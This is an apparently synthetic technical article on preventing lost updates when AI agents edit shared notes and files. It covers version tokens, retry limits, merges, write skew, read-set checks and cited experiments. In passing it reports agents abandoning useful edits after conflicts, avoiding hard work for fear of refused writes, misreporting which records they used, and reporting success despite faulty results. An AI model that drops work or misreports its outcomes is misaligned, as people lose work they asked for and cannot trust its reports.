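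In other cases, the service provides a token but the connector loses it. tianpan.co describes how this happens with Google Calendar, which includes an ETag with each event. The client library may drop the ETag when it converts the response into an object. The tool may also ignore the ETag, or read it but never put it in the If-Match field. If the model's write then erases a person's change, the model still gets an ordinary success response. A developer can find the fault by logging and comparing the tokens in the read response and the write request.

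### Coding agents and files on disk

Coding agents usually edit files on a disk, and ordinary file systems don't check version tokens, so some runtimes check for changes themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the model to read a file before editing it, and its editing tool rejects the edit if the file has changed on disk since that read. The model doesn't have to copy a token. If a programmer fixes a bug in the file after the agent has read it, the agent has to read the file again before it can make its own edit.

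This protection has a small gap because the check and the write are separate steps on an ordinary file system. STORM, the multi-agent coding system described earlier, closes the gap by making the two steps atomic. However, its agents have to state the version they expect, so they can make the copying errors that a runtime-held token avoids.

An agent with command-line access can also bypass the editing tool. If it rewrites the refund note with a shell command or a short script, the runtime receives only the command and may not be able to determine which files it changes. For notes that people also edit, the safest arrangement is to make the files read-only to the shell and let the agent save changes only through the editing tool, which checks them.

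## Handling a refused write

When the store refuses the agent's write at 10:05, the person's 14-day edit is safe, but the note still has no gift-card line. The agent's edit can go one of four ways:

| Choice | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read the new version and redo the edit | Most edits to prose | Another writer saves first again |
| Merge the two edits by program | Lists and other text whose lines don't depend on each other | The merged note contradicts itself |
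| Drop the edit | The new version already contains it or makes it pointless | Useful work disappears |
| Ask a person | The two edits reflect incompatible decisions | The edit has to wait |

Anthropic's advice for its memory store is "Retrieve the memory and retry." A program can follow that advice and still make the fresh-token error described earlier. If it takes only the hash of the 14-day text and resends the agent's old draft, the store accepts the write a minute later, the refund period goes back to 30 days, and the newer edit is lost.

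After a refused write, ordinary retry code tends to resend an agent's old draft. In a database program, the retry loop usually contains the read, the calculation and the write, so each attempt starts from current data. Escriva points out that repeating all of this takes milliseconds. An agent reads and drafts in model calls before the write tool runs, so a loop inside the write tool repeats only the write. tianpan.co's *Multi-User Shared Agent State* therefore tells developers to repeat the full reasoning step after a version mismatch.

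### How much work to repeat

Starting again from scratch after every conflict is safe but wasteful. Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten workloads in which agents working in parallel interfered with each other, and found an average of 0.95 restarts per trial. The agents used 1.83 times as many tokens as when they ran one after another, and took slightly longer.

CoAgent has the model check whether the change affects its plan and repeat only the steps that relied on the old value. In its developers' tests, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 15% more tokens. In 5% of trials, the model, an inexpensive one called DeepSeek v4 flash, misjudged whether a change mattered. CoAgent also notifies agents of changes while they are still working, so repeating only the affected steps doesn't account for all of the savings.

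The refund agent can keep most of its work in the same way. It spent most of its five minutes looking up the gift-card terms, and the new refund period doesn't change those. It only has to read version 8 and redraft its line.

A shorter retry is also less likely to collide with another edit. Suppose other people make six edits an hour. If every attempt takes five minutes, the chance of three refusals in a row is about 6%, using the formula given earlier. If the second and third attempts take 30 seconds each, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

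### A three-way merge of the refund note

A program can sometimes combine the edits without another model call. A three-way merge compares both new texts with the version they started from:

| Version 7, which the agent read | Version 8, saved by the person | The agent's draft | Merged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds are available for 30 days. | Refunds are available for **14** days. | Refunds are available for 30 days. | Refunds are available for **14** days. |
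| Customers need a receipt. | Customers need a receipt. | Customers need a receipt. | Customers need a receipt. |
| (no line) | (no line) | **Unused gift cards are refundable.** | **Unused gift cards are refundable.** |

If only one writer changed a line, the merge takes that change. If both made the same change, it keeps one copy. If they changed the line in different ways, it reports a conflict. Git's `merge-file` command applies these rules to three files.

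The merge requires the text of version 7, the version the agent read. If a program has only version 8 and the draft, it finds "14 days" in one and "30 days" in the other and can't determine which is the new edit. The runtime therefore has to save both the token and the text the agent read.

The program then sends the merged text with token 8. If the store refuses that too, the next merge must start from version 8. Suppose the person has restored "30 days" in version 9. If the program still starts from version 7, it finds "30 days" in both 7 and 9 but "14 days" in its own merged text, so it treats the 14 as its own edit and overwrites the person's latest change. A merge that starts from version 8 correctly keeps the 30.

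Merging works best on lists. Lhotka (2026), in *Syncing Claude Memory Across Workstations*, describes a tool that keeps Claude Code's memory files in sync across up to six environments. Each project has an index file, MEMORY.md, which several machines may add to while disconnected. Git's normal merge would put conflict markers in the middle of the index, and Claude would read them as part of its memory, so Lhotka wrote a merge program that keeps the entries from both sides. Conflicts in other memory files are rare, and Lhotka resolves them by hand.

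Keeping everything from both sides can bring back an entry that one side deleted. Lhotka had this problem with whole files. If a file was missing from one machine, the user might have deleted it there, or it might not have arrived yet. The tool now keeps a list of the files present at the last successful sync. If a missing file is on the list, the user deleted it. The list serves the same purpose as version 7 in the refund example.

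### Merges that succeed and are still wrong

An automatic merge can bring back the contradiction that separate field tokens allowed, even after the version check has blocked it. If the agent's new line says gift cards follow the same 30-day limit, the two writers have still changed different lines, so the merge reports no conflict and saves both changes.

Lyu and colleagues make the same criticism of line-based merges of program code, which may combine two edits cleanly into a program that doesn't compile. Escriva thinks line-based merging suits prose less well than code. Edits to code are mostly local, and lines often match units of meaning, but people and agents summarise, reorganise and rewrite prose. For a policy note, the agent should read the merged text before the program saves it.

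Another option is to have a model merge the two edits. Khan compared this with refusing and retrying on 45 pairs of conflicting edits, using GPT-4o-mini. The store accepted every retry. The median time was 2.4 seconds with a retry and 4.4 seconds with a model merge. Khan also ran the same merge prompt twice on each pair. In two thirds of pairs, less than 60% of the distinct words used across the two results appeared in both. A developer therefore can't test a merge once and expect the same text next time. This doesn't show that the merges were wrong, since two texts can use different words and mean the same thing.

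The speed comparison doesn't measure one advantage of retrying, which is that the agent that wrote the draft still has its instructions and research in context. A separate merging model may have only the texts, and Lyu and colleagues say a reviewer in that position usually can't work out what each author intended.

### When both writers changed the same sentence

Some text conflicts are easy to resolve. If the agent had changed the first line to "Refunds are available for 30 days, including gift cards", a line-based merge would report a conflict because the person changed that line too. But the agent was asked only to add gift cards and copied the "30" from version 7, so the right result is "Refunds are available for 14 days, including gift cards."

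Now suppose that a sales manager had told the agent to extend the refund period to 60 days for the holidays:

| Text | Refund period |
|---|---|
| Version 7 | 30 days |
| Version 8, saved by the person | 14 days |
| The agent's draft | 60 days |

Both writers meant to change the number. A program could choose the later edit, the shorter period or the more senior author, but nothing in the three texts indicates which the company would want. Averaging the two would produce 37 days, which neither writer intended. Khan gives a similar example in which one agent writes that a system uses the PostgreSQL database and another writes that it uses DynamoDB, so no merge can preserve both statements.

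Redoing the edit doesn't resolve the conflict either. If the agent follows its instruction, it reads "14 days", replaces it with "60 days" and sends the correct token. The store accepts the write, though the person who chose 14 may know nothing about the holiday offer. The agent should instead show both edits to people who can decide between them, such as the sales manager and the person who saved version 8.

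Khan also found that retries can cause contradictions to accumulate. Four agents revised one shared record, such as an investment plan. A model judged that the final text contradicted itself in all 90 trials with a version check and retries, compared with 77 of 90 with last-writer-wins. The retries preserved more of the agents' work, including incompatible decisions, such as one patch setting the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. Khan recommends having agents take turns on this kind of record.

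*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) proposes a program that scores two conflicting claims on how recent they are, how good their evidence is, and how reliable each source has been on the subject. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps the existing claim active and stores the new one as a pending conflict.

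They compared this rule with last-writer-wins on a question-answering test and a synthetic test of agent memory:

| Test and rule | Conflicts decided | Decisions that rejected an available right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, last-writer-wins | 89.5% | 12.2% |
| Questions, scoring rule | 20.6% | 3.9% |
| Synthetic memory, last-writer-wins | 96.6% | 23.3% |
| Synthetic memory, scoring rule | 57.7% | 12.7% |

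The rule reduced bad replacements but left many conflicts for someone else to settle. It suits factual claims, where evidence can favour one side. A refund period is a decision, so evidence about customers or competitors wouldn't show which number the company had chosen. Marking the second edit as pending is still useful for decisions, because the program keeps the edit without presenting it as current policy.

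### What the refusal should tell the model

The wording of a refusal can change what a model does next. Zheng and colleagues, whose ShiftGuard experiments appear in the previous section, took 1,839 refused writes for which no retry was safe. In one kind of case, an agent had asked to promote a data snapshot that had since failed validation. The right response was to stop. Zheng and colleagues gave four small open models different explanations of the refusal and counted how often they tried again:

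| Explanation | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a lagging copy of the record | 48.2% | 97% | 31% |
| The version changed, with the true state | 26.6% | 87% | 5% |
| A precondition failed, with the true state | 5.2% | 13% | 2% |
| Which precondition failed, with the true state | 1.6% | 5% | 0.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported results and differences. Llama-3.2-3B has the most influence on the average. It kept trying even when it had the true state, and largely stopped once the message said that a precondition had failed. For the other three models, replacing the lagging copy with the true state accounted for most of the difference.

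A version check wouldn't reliably stop these retries, because a retry passes if it includes the new version number. The store would also have to check the precondition itself.

After a refusal, the agent needs to reread the record from the source, not from a search index or a delayed local copy. The refusal message should also include more than "version changed". A refund note has no formal preconditions to report, but the runtime can show the agent what the other writer changed. ShiftGuard didn't test that kind of message, and its tasks were infrastructure operations, so its percentages may not apply to notes.

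STORM, the shared workspace for coding agents described earlier, builds this information into every refusal. According to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, the agent receives:

- the current text of the file it tried to write
- a diff, which lists the lines added and removed since the agent's last read, if that file has changed
- a list of other files the agent has read that are now out of date, with their old and new versions.

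For the refund note, the diff would show "30 days" removed and "14 days" added. The list might show that /policies/exceptions.md has gone from version 3 to version 4. The agent can use the diff and the list to redo its edit without reading every file again. If the store returns only an error, as Anthropic's does, the runtime has to fetch the current text and compare it with the copy it saved when the agent read the note.

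STORM also gives the refused agent a short reservation on the file, so that it has time to finish one retry. Without a reservation, a slow agent's writes can be refused repeatedly. If agent A needs a minute to redo its edit and agent B saves a small change every 40 seconds, B changes the file during each of A's attempts and A never succeeds. Two agents can also take turns making each other's reads out of date. The reservation has to expire by itself, or an agent that crashes will leave the file blocked.

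Reservations can't prevent needless refusals when agents edit different parts of the same file. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* warns that heavily shared files become bottlenecks. Tracking versions of smaller pieces of a file would reduce these refusals, but the system would have to update each piece's location after every edit.

### Useful edits that agents drop

A model that always gave up would have had a perfect score in the ShiftGuard experiment, but on a shared knowledge base it would abandon every edit that conflicted with someone else's.

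Chroma ran into this problem with an early version of Foundation, in which many agents build a wiki together. The prototype used Git to resolve conflicts, and Escriva writes that it threw away more finished work than anything else the company tried. Escriva describes eight cases in which an agent abandoned a write:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent gave up after repeated conflicts | 3 |
| The agent's read was stale, or it had to read again before writing | 4 |
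| The write was no longer necessary | 1 |

Only the last agent was right to stop, because it reread the wiki's root page and found that another agent had already added the entry. One of the others wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." Escriva doesn't say how many writes succeeded, so the eight cases don't give a failure rate.

Most of the agents Escriva quotes were trying to update the root page, where many agents need to add something. If an agent saves a new page but skips the update that would link to it from the root page, a reader who starts there may not find it. No test for lost updates would detect the missing link, because nothing has overwritten anyone's text.

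Zheng and colleagues measured this in a smaller run with three models, in which some competing changes were harmful and others harmless. The models gave up after 55.8% of the 432 refusals, and 31.9% of their retries were unsafe. The experiment was designed so that about 192 of the refused writes could safely have gone ahead, but the models made only about 130 safe retries. They therefore dropped at least 60 of the harmless writes, or about a third, and repeated many of the harmful ones.

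Agents may also start to avoid work that is likely to cause conflicting writes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a system for large groups of coding agents in which a write failed if the shared state had changed since the agent's last read. The agents became risk-averse. They made small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems. Cursor attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy, so the refusals may not have caused it. But an agent that judges its success by whether its writes go through has a reason to avoid writes that might be refused.

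### A retry procedure with a limit

The runtime should control the retries, because it can count attempts and make sure that each one ends in a recorded outcome. It needs to keep the instruction the agent received, the text and token it read, and the draft the store refused. For the refund note, the procedure is:

1. **Check the error.** Continue only if the record's version has changed. A missing condition or a path already in use needs a different fix.
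2. **Read the note again from the source.** Get the text and token together, and give the new text to the model before saving the new token. If somebody has deleted the note, ask a person whether to create it again.
3. **Show the model what changed.** Send the current text, a diff from the version it read, and its original instruction. Ask it to redo the edit, explain why the edit is no longer needed, or report that it conflicts with a newer decision.
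4. **Look for old text coming back.** Compare the new draft with the version the agent first read and the current one. If the other writer changed a line and the draft changes it back, hold the write.
5. **Send the new draft with the new token.** If the store refuses it, return to the first step.
6. **Stop after three attempts in total.** Save the draft for a person to review, and tell them it is there.

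The fourth step catches the most common bad retry. If the agent submits its old text again, the write would change "14 days" back to "30 days", the value in version 7. Comparing the new draft only with the refused one would miss this if the model had reworded the gift-card line. The check can also block a deliberate return to 30 days, so the runtime should let a person approve the write.

Three attempts is a reasonable starting limit, since three refusals in a row should be rare if each retry is quick. If they happen often, the record changes too frequently for this method, and raising the limit would mostly add work. When the same event triggers several agents and their writes collide, a short random delay before each retry can spread them out. The agent should wait before rereading the record, because a delay between the read and the write gives other writers more time to change it.

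Every task should end with one of these outcomes, stored where a person can find it:

| Outcome | What the runtime records |
|---|---|
| Saved | The new version number |
| Already present | The version that contains the edit |
| No longer needed | The agent's reason |
| Needs a decision | Both edits and the names of their authors |
| Out of attempts | The last draft and the number of refusals |

Only the first two outcomes mean the gift-card line is in the note. In the other cases, the agent must not tell the person who requested the line that it was added. Counting the last three outcomes for each record will also show where agents are dropping work. In Chroma's prototype, such a count would have pointed to the root page.

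The runtime can save an unfinished edit as a new record, for example at /pending/refunds-run-52.md. Each run has its own number, so these records don't overwrite each other. The record should include the draft and the version it was based on. If a person approves the gift-card line two days later, the refund note may have reached version 12, and whoever applies the edit will have to redo it on that version.

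## Checking the other records a write relied on

A token on the refund note can't detect a change to /policies/exceptions.md. If the agent relied on that file for the note's gift-card line and the file has since changed, the store still accepts the write, and the line may depend on an exception that no longer exists.

Catching this takes a check on the agent's read set, which is the full list of records it consulted, with the version of each.

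### Two correct updates with a wrong result

Suppose the company wants customers to have at least one way to return an unused gift card. One manager asks agent A to end gift-card refunds, provided customers can still exchange the cards. Another manager asks agent B to end exchanges, provided customers can still get refunds.

| Time | Event | /policies/refunds.md | /policies/exchanges.md |
|---|---|---|---|
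| 10:00 | Both agents read both notes | Version 7, gift cards refundable | Version 4, gift cards exchangeable |
| 10:04 | A updates the refund note with token 7 | Version 8, not refundable | Version 4, exchangeable |
| 10:05 | B updates the exchange note with token 4 | Version 8, not refundable | Version 5, not exchangeable |

Both tokens were correct and neither agent overwrote anything, but a customer with an unwanted gift card now can't return it at all. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the second would have found its condition false and left its note unchanged.

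Database engineers call this write skew, a name that goes back to *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, a 1995 paper on the guarantees databases give. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates it with a hospital rota. Two doctors are on call, and either may leave if the other stays. Both check the list at the same moment, see two names, and sign off, leaving no one on call. The pattern needs only two records, which *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) calls x and y. One transaction reads x and writes y, while the other reads y and writes x.

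Showing both agents the same consistent picture doesn't help. Both notes were accurate at 10:00, and each agent reasoned correctly from them. Many databases still offer no more than this by default. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads a fixed view of the data from the moment it started, and the database refuses it only if another transaction has written to the same record in the meantime. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a current Amazon database that supports only this level. Its designers didn't want reads to cause refusals, because reads are much more common than writes. They give customers two workarounds for rules that span several records:

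- The SQL clause `FOR UPDATE` makes a concurrent change to a row count as a conflict even if the transaction only reads that row.
- A table design can force both transactions to update a row they share.

Keeping related rules in one record also works in a memory store that can check only one record at a time. If the company keeps both gift-card rules in one note, A's edit changes that note's token, so the store rejects B's write.

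### Checking everything the agent read

Merging notes isn't practical when an agent has read a dozen of them. STORM, the shared workspace for coding agents described earlier, instead checks the whole read set at every write. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* gives the rule, which in words is:

a write is valid only if, for every file the agent has read, version read = current version.

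The store would check the version of every record an agent relied on, including the file it wants to change. In the gift-card example, B read version 7 of the refund note, which is at version 8 by 10:05. The store would refuse B's edit to the exchange note, and B would reread the refund note, find that refunds had ended, and leave exchanges in place. This is the validation step that Kung and Robinson proposed in 1981, applied to files and agents.

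The comparison and the write have to be atomic, as they do for one record, but this is harder with several. Suppose A and B finish at the same instant. One program compares both notes for A and finds versions 7 and 4, another finds the same for B, and each then writes to a different note. A condition on the row being written doesn't detect this conflict. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single conditional update can test the row it changes, but testing other rows requires coordination with whoever writes to them.

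In PostgreSQL, the program can put the comparison and the write in one transaction at the `SERIALIZABLE` level. If two such transactions conflict, PostgreSQL refuses one of them. The program can also lock every row it compares. The model has finished drafting before the program takes these locks, so the database holds them only for milliseconds. In Redis, an in-memory database, the program can use the `WATCH` command on each record in the read set, and Redis abandons the write if any of them has changed. Chroma's conditional transactions also cover several records.

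HTTP's If-Match and the version fields of the hosted memory stores cover only the record that the request changes. With such a store, the runtime can look up the current versions of the other records the agent read just before it writes, and stop if any has changed since the agent read it. If ten records each get six edits an hour and the gap between the lookup and the write is 50 milliseconds, this check misses a change about once in 1,200 writes. Two agents that finish together can still both pass the check before either writes, so it is a fallback for stores that offer nothing better.

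### A faulty image copied during its repair

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which several records ended up wrong together, although no agent overwrote another's work and every read was accurate. Two agents were working on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software in units called deployments. Each deployment runs from an image, a packaged copy of a program. A faulty release had put the wrong image on three deployments, including one named geo, and agent A had to find and repair all three. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would later take a small share of real traffic, and was told to use the same image as geo.

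| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A finds three with the wrong image |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B has the faulty image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | The canary has the faulty image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments | geo is correct, the canary isn't |

Both agents reported success, and the fault would have stayed hidden until the next release sent customers to the canary. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the right image, because B would have copied a repaired geo or A would have found four faulty deployments instead of three.

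Giving each agent its own files to edit, a common precaution, would not have helped, because the agents were already writing to separate records. A only repaired existing deployments, and B only created a new one.

STORM's rule, applied to the deployments each agent had read, would also have accepted every write. When B created the canary, geo had not changed since B read it. When A made its repairs, nobody else had touched the three deployments, but the list had gained an entry since A read it. Database engineers call such an entry a phantom, and a check on individual records can't detect one. The list needs its own version token that changes whenever somebody adds or removes an entry. A folder of notes needs one too if an agent has concluded from the folder's contents that no note on a subject exists.

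A token on the list would have blocked A's repair at 8.2 seconds and made A look again. That might not have been enough, because in the recorded run A listed the canary in its closing check but judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix.

The timing of the check matters too. Lyu and colleagues also ran the case with conventional validation, which compares an agent's reads with the current state when the agent finishes its task. By then A had repaired geo, so B failed the check and started again. The resulting canary was correct, but about 32 seconds of B's work was lost. The whole run took 63.7 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other. Their system, CoAgent, notified B of the new image while B was still working, and B changed that one setting.

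For shared notes, the runtime can keep the read set after the last write and check it once more before the agent reports that it is done. If a source has changed since that write, the agent still has its work in context and can correct the note. Other agents may already have read the wrong version, so the runtime should do this final check in addition to the one at each write.

### Does the stricter rule produce better work?

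The main test of STORM used Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 real Python projects with the working code removed. Agents write the missing code, and the score is the share of each project's tests that pass. A manager agent divided the work among up to four others, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Arrangement | Mean pass rate per project | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
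| Several agents, told to keep apart | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Several agents, separate copies merged later | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |
| STORM without explanatory comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |

Most of STORM's lead comes from code comments rather than the version check. Its agents had to write a comment above each piece of code giving their name and the code's purpose, and to leave other agents' comments in place. Without these comments, the mean pass rate fell by 11.6 points, leaving STORM 5.5 points ahead of agents that were only told to keep apart.

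Chance could account for a gap of that size. The mean covers only 16 projects, so one project that goes from failing nearly all its tests to passing them raises it by about six points. The project pyjwt passed 5.8% of its tests when agents worked in separate copies and 100% under STORM. The gap could also come from STORM's shared workspace, where agents could read each other's code as soon as it was saved, which separate copies prevent. Isolating the effect of the check would take a run that keeps the comments and the shared workspace but accepts every write.

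With two other models, STORM again had a higher mean pass rate than separate copies but a lower one than a single agent. On Qwen 3.6 Plus, the rates were 70.5% for STORM, 57.4% for separate copies and 75.3% for a single agent. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, they were 63.2%, 44.0% and 65.2%, respectively. However, STORM passed the largest share of all tests with every model because it did better on the biggest projects.

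The results suggest that coordinating agents as they write works better than merging their work at the end. STORM's lead over using separate copies was largest on projects whose files depend heavily on one another, reaching 34.6 points with Sonnet. Outdated reads should do the most harm on those projects, but comments and seeing other agents' code early should also help most there.

### Rebuilding the read set from requests

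To check a read set, a program first needs to know what is in it. STORM records the files that agents open with its own editing tool. S-Bus does the same for records that agents fetch over HTTP, without any change to the agents' code apart from an identifier in each request. Khan describes it as ETags plus a log of what the server has delivered. It works in five steps:

1. An agent requests a record, and the server adds the record's name and version to that agent's log before it replies.
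2. The agent drafts its change and sends it, with the version of the target record it expects.
3. The server blocks all other writes for a moment and compares every other record in the log with its current version. If one has changed, it refuses the write.
4. It compares the target's version with the one the agent sent, as an ordinary version check does.
5. If everything matches, it saves the change, raises the version number and lets other writes continue.

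Khan tested this with four agents planning a data pipeline. Each agent owned the plan for one part, such as storage or monitoring, and read the plans for all four. The agents never wrote to each other's records, so an ordinary version check would have had nothing to refuse. The server counted how many saved changes rested on an outdated version of another agent's plan:

| Read-set check | Saved changes | Based on an outdated plan |
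|---|---|---|
| Off | 639 | 590 (92.3%) |
| On | 638 | 0 |

The zero confirms that the check works as designed, since the server refuses exactly the writes being counted. The 92.3% is more informative because it shows how often agents working in parallel rely on outdated text. That rate also reflects the test's design, in which all four agents kept rewriting plans the others depended on.

To prevent those 590 writes, agents had to redo nearly every change once, because the server refused about 15 writes in each trial and saved about 16. Khan didn't measure whether the check improved the plans. In a separate test of 600 runs, in which each agent again had its own record, a model judged the results coherent every time, with or without the check. That test therefore couldn't show a benefit, and nobody had compared the model's ratings with a person's. The evidence that read-set checks prevent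 outdated reads is much stronger than the evidence that they improve what agents produce.

A team can get the same protection from PostgreSQL at its `SERIALIZABLE` level or from Redis with `WATCH`. Khan stress-tested both alongside S-Bus. The three systems together received 472,750 writes, refused 427,308 because of conflicts, and saved none that rested on an outdated read. PostgreSQL was 13 to 15 times as slow as S-Bus in an earlier comparison, but with four agents that meant about 1.4 seconds for a whole run instead of 0.1, which hardly matters when an agent takes minutes to draft. Much of the gap also disappeared when Khan rewrote the connecting software in the same language as S-Bus. S-Bus does add the log, which a team using a database would have to build into its runtime.

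### How long to keep the log

Agents often use a record long after they fetch it. Khan studied 8,400 steps of coding work and found that only 26.1% of the agents' references to records were to one fetched in the same step. The agents knew the rest from earlier in the conversation. A runtime that starts a new read set at each step would therefore miss about three quarters of the records an agent refers to.

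Keeping the log for the whole session closes most of this gap. If an agent fetches version 3 of the exceptions file at step 5 and relies on it at step 12, the log still lists version 3, so the server can compare it with the current version. In another test, the session log contained 99.8% of the records that agents said they had used.

Those reports aren't reliable. In a sample of 400, 32% of the claimed uses weren't real by a model's assessment, and 49% by a person's. Khan therefore lowers the estimate of coverage to less than 70%, but that doesn't follow, because nearly every claimed record was in the log, and so nearly every real use among them was too. Records that the agents used but didn't report are a greater source of uncertainty, and this measure can't count them.

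The runtime should keep each entry for as long as the corresponding text remains in the model's context. If it drops the entry for the exceptions file after an hour while version 3 is still in context, the next write may rely on the old text without any check.

A request log also has no entry for text that reaches the model by another route. A person may paste last week's refund policy into the conversation, or a search tool may return an old passage from the index. The runtime can log a search result if the index stores the note's path and version with each passage, but it has no version to record for pasted text.

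### When an agent inherits another agent's plan

A complete read set can also be the wrong one to check. Suppose agent A reads version 7 of the refund note and saves a plan for updating the help pages that includes the line "tell customers they have 30 days". A person then changes the note to 14 days. Agent B picks up the plan and reads version 8 of the note as a precaution, but still follows the plan and writes "30 days" on a help page. Every version in B's read set is current because B read the latest plan and the latest note. The outdated version is in A's read set.

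Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, tested this kind of handover with S-Bus's check. The session log caught all 30 changes that the researchers introduced between planning and acting when one agent did both, but none of 30 when a second agent inherited the plan. When the researchers gave the same check the versions that the planner had used, it caught all 30.

The paper's system, PlanFence, stores those versions with the plan. In the example, A's plan would include a line such as "based on /policies/refunds.md, version 7". Before B acts, a program follows that link, finds that the note is now at version 8, and requests a new plan. If a plan is based on a summary that is itself based on the note, the program follows the links through the summary to the note.

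Chen and colleagues tried this in 30 live tasks, each involving five agents, including a planner, an executor and an auditor. They changed a requirement after the planning stage of every task. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. An executor that fetched the new requirement only after deciding what to do acted on the old plan every time, as expected. In a fairer comparison, the executor fetched the requirement before deciding. It then adapted its action in 28 of the 30 tasks but completed none of them, because the auditor still had the old requirement and undid the correct action. Every agent in a chain therefore needs the current inputs, including those that only review.

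PlanFence depends on application code to record what each plan used, and its check is not atomic with the action that follows. In one live run, an input changed after the check but before the action took effect.

Reviewing steps create a similar gap when the runtime validates reads only at a write. A step might read a customer's record, decide "this refund qualifies" and pass the decision on. It writes nothing, so the check never runs. Khan found that outdated decisions got through this way in 3% of sessions on a workload where agents sorted incoming cases. The gap can be closed either by checking the read set when a step hands over its decision or by sending the versions along with the decision.

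### Why long read sets cause so many refusals

Each record in the read set is another chance for somebody else's edit to block the write. For n records that each change at rate r while the agent works for time t, the formula given earlier becomes

chance that at least one has changed = 1 − e^(−nrt).

If each record is edited six times an hour and the work takes five minutes, as in the opening example, the chance that at least one record changes during the work rises from 39% with one record to 99% with ten.

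| Edits to each record | 1 record | 3 records | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.35% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 16% |
| One an hour | 8.0% | 22% | 57% | 98% |
| Six an hour | 39% | 78% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An agent that started over after every refusal would need about 148 attempts on average in the ten-record case, or more than 12 hours to add one line. If the agent rereads only what has changed, so that a retry takes 30 seconds, the chance of another refusal falls to 39%. These figures are too high when one event changes several records at once, because a single refusal then accounts for all of those changes.

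Agents tend to have long read sets. Lyu and colleagues note that agents search entire code repositories and list whole groups of resources before they start work. Many of the resulting write refusals are needless, because the agent read the changed record but never used it.

Asking a model which records it used is a risky way to shorten the list. When Khan had other models infer this from an agent's output, they missed between 23% and 41% of the records the agent reported using. A search for the records' names missed 93%. Chen and colleagues point out that a missing entry leaves a change unchecked, while an unnecessary one can only cause extra work.

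It is better if the developer decides in advance which kinds of record can block a write, and the runtime applies that choice to its own list of reads. For an edit to the refund note, changes under /policies/ should block the write, but changes to the agents' activity log shouldn't. If this cuts the list from ten records to three, and each record gets one edit an hour, the chance of a refusal falls from 57% to 22%.

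## When to refuse, lock, append or notify

A version check adds almost no overhead when the store accepts the write. When the store refuses it, the agent has to redo work, and on a busy record the repeated work can exceed the original task. Other methods avoid refusals. An agent can lock out other writers, writers can append text without changing what is already there, or the runtime can notify an agent of a change while the agent is still working.

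### What retries cost

Suppose, as before, that other writers change a record at rate r and that each attempt takes the agent time t. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−rt). If a refused agent starts over and faces the same odds each time, the average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success:

expected attempts = 1 / e^(−rt) = e^(rt).

In the opening example, with six edits an hour and five minutes of work, rt is 0.5 and the agent needs about 1.65 attempts. A five-minute job therefore takes 8.2 minutes of work on average. The cost climbs steeply for longer tasks because the time is in the exponent. This table keeps the rate at six edits an hour:

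| First attempt | Attempts if each starts over | Total work | Total work if each retry takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.65 | 8.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 | 27 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 7.4 | 2.5 hours | 20.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 10 hours | 30.5 minutes |

In the last column, the agent keeps its research and redoes only the affected part. So a version check can suit long tasks on busy records, as long as a refusal doesn't force the agent to start again.

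Without the check, every two five-minute tasks that end by writing back the whole note would erase one edit on average. Protecting one edit takes about 6.5 minutes of agent work if the agent starts over, or 25 seconds with short retries.

Khan measured token use over 155 sessions with GPT-4o-mini, varying how many agents competed for the same records. Token use rose linearly with the refusal rate, by about one extra generated answer per refusal. The overhead stayed below 15% until the refusal rate reached about 14%. For a five-minute task, that rate corresponds to slightly less than two edits an hour by other people.

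### Refusing only when a needed fact has changed

Some refusals protect nothing. If an agent wants to promote a data snapshot, an entry in the snapshot's audit field raises the version but has no bearing on the promotion. A condition check avoids this by testing the facts that the action needs:

`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 52 AND validation = 'PASSED' AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND promoted = false`

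Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of check in their PostgreSQL experiment. Each method faced 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials with no change:

| Condition for the write | Harmful changes blocked | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the whole database has changed | 100% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has the version the runtime read | 100% | 80% | 38.1% |
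| The needed facts still hold | 100% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column includes tasks that the competing writer had already completed correctly.

The version check blocked 80% of the harmless writes because of how the script divided the cases. In 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless cases, the competing writer changed the record itself, and the check blocked every write. In the other 320, the competing writer changed something elsewhere, and the check blocked none. An even split would have produced 50%. The rate is specific to this script, but in other systems too, a version check refuses a write after any change to the record, whether or not the change matters.

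In a second test, sixteen writers changed records at random moments while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version check's needless refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. At the 10% share, agents safely completed 37.0% of attempts with version checks and 38.8% with condition checks. At the 70% share, the figures were 33.5% and 77.8%. A team can estimate its own share of harmless changes by counting the edits in a record's history that would not have altered an agent's decision.

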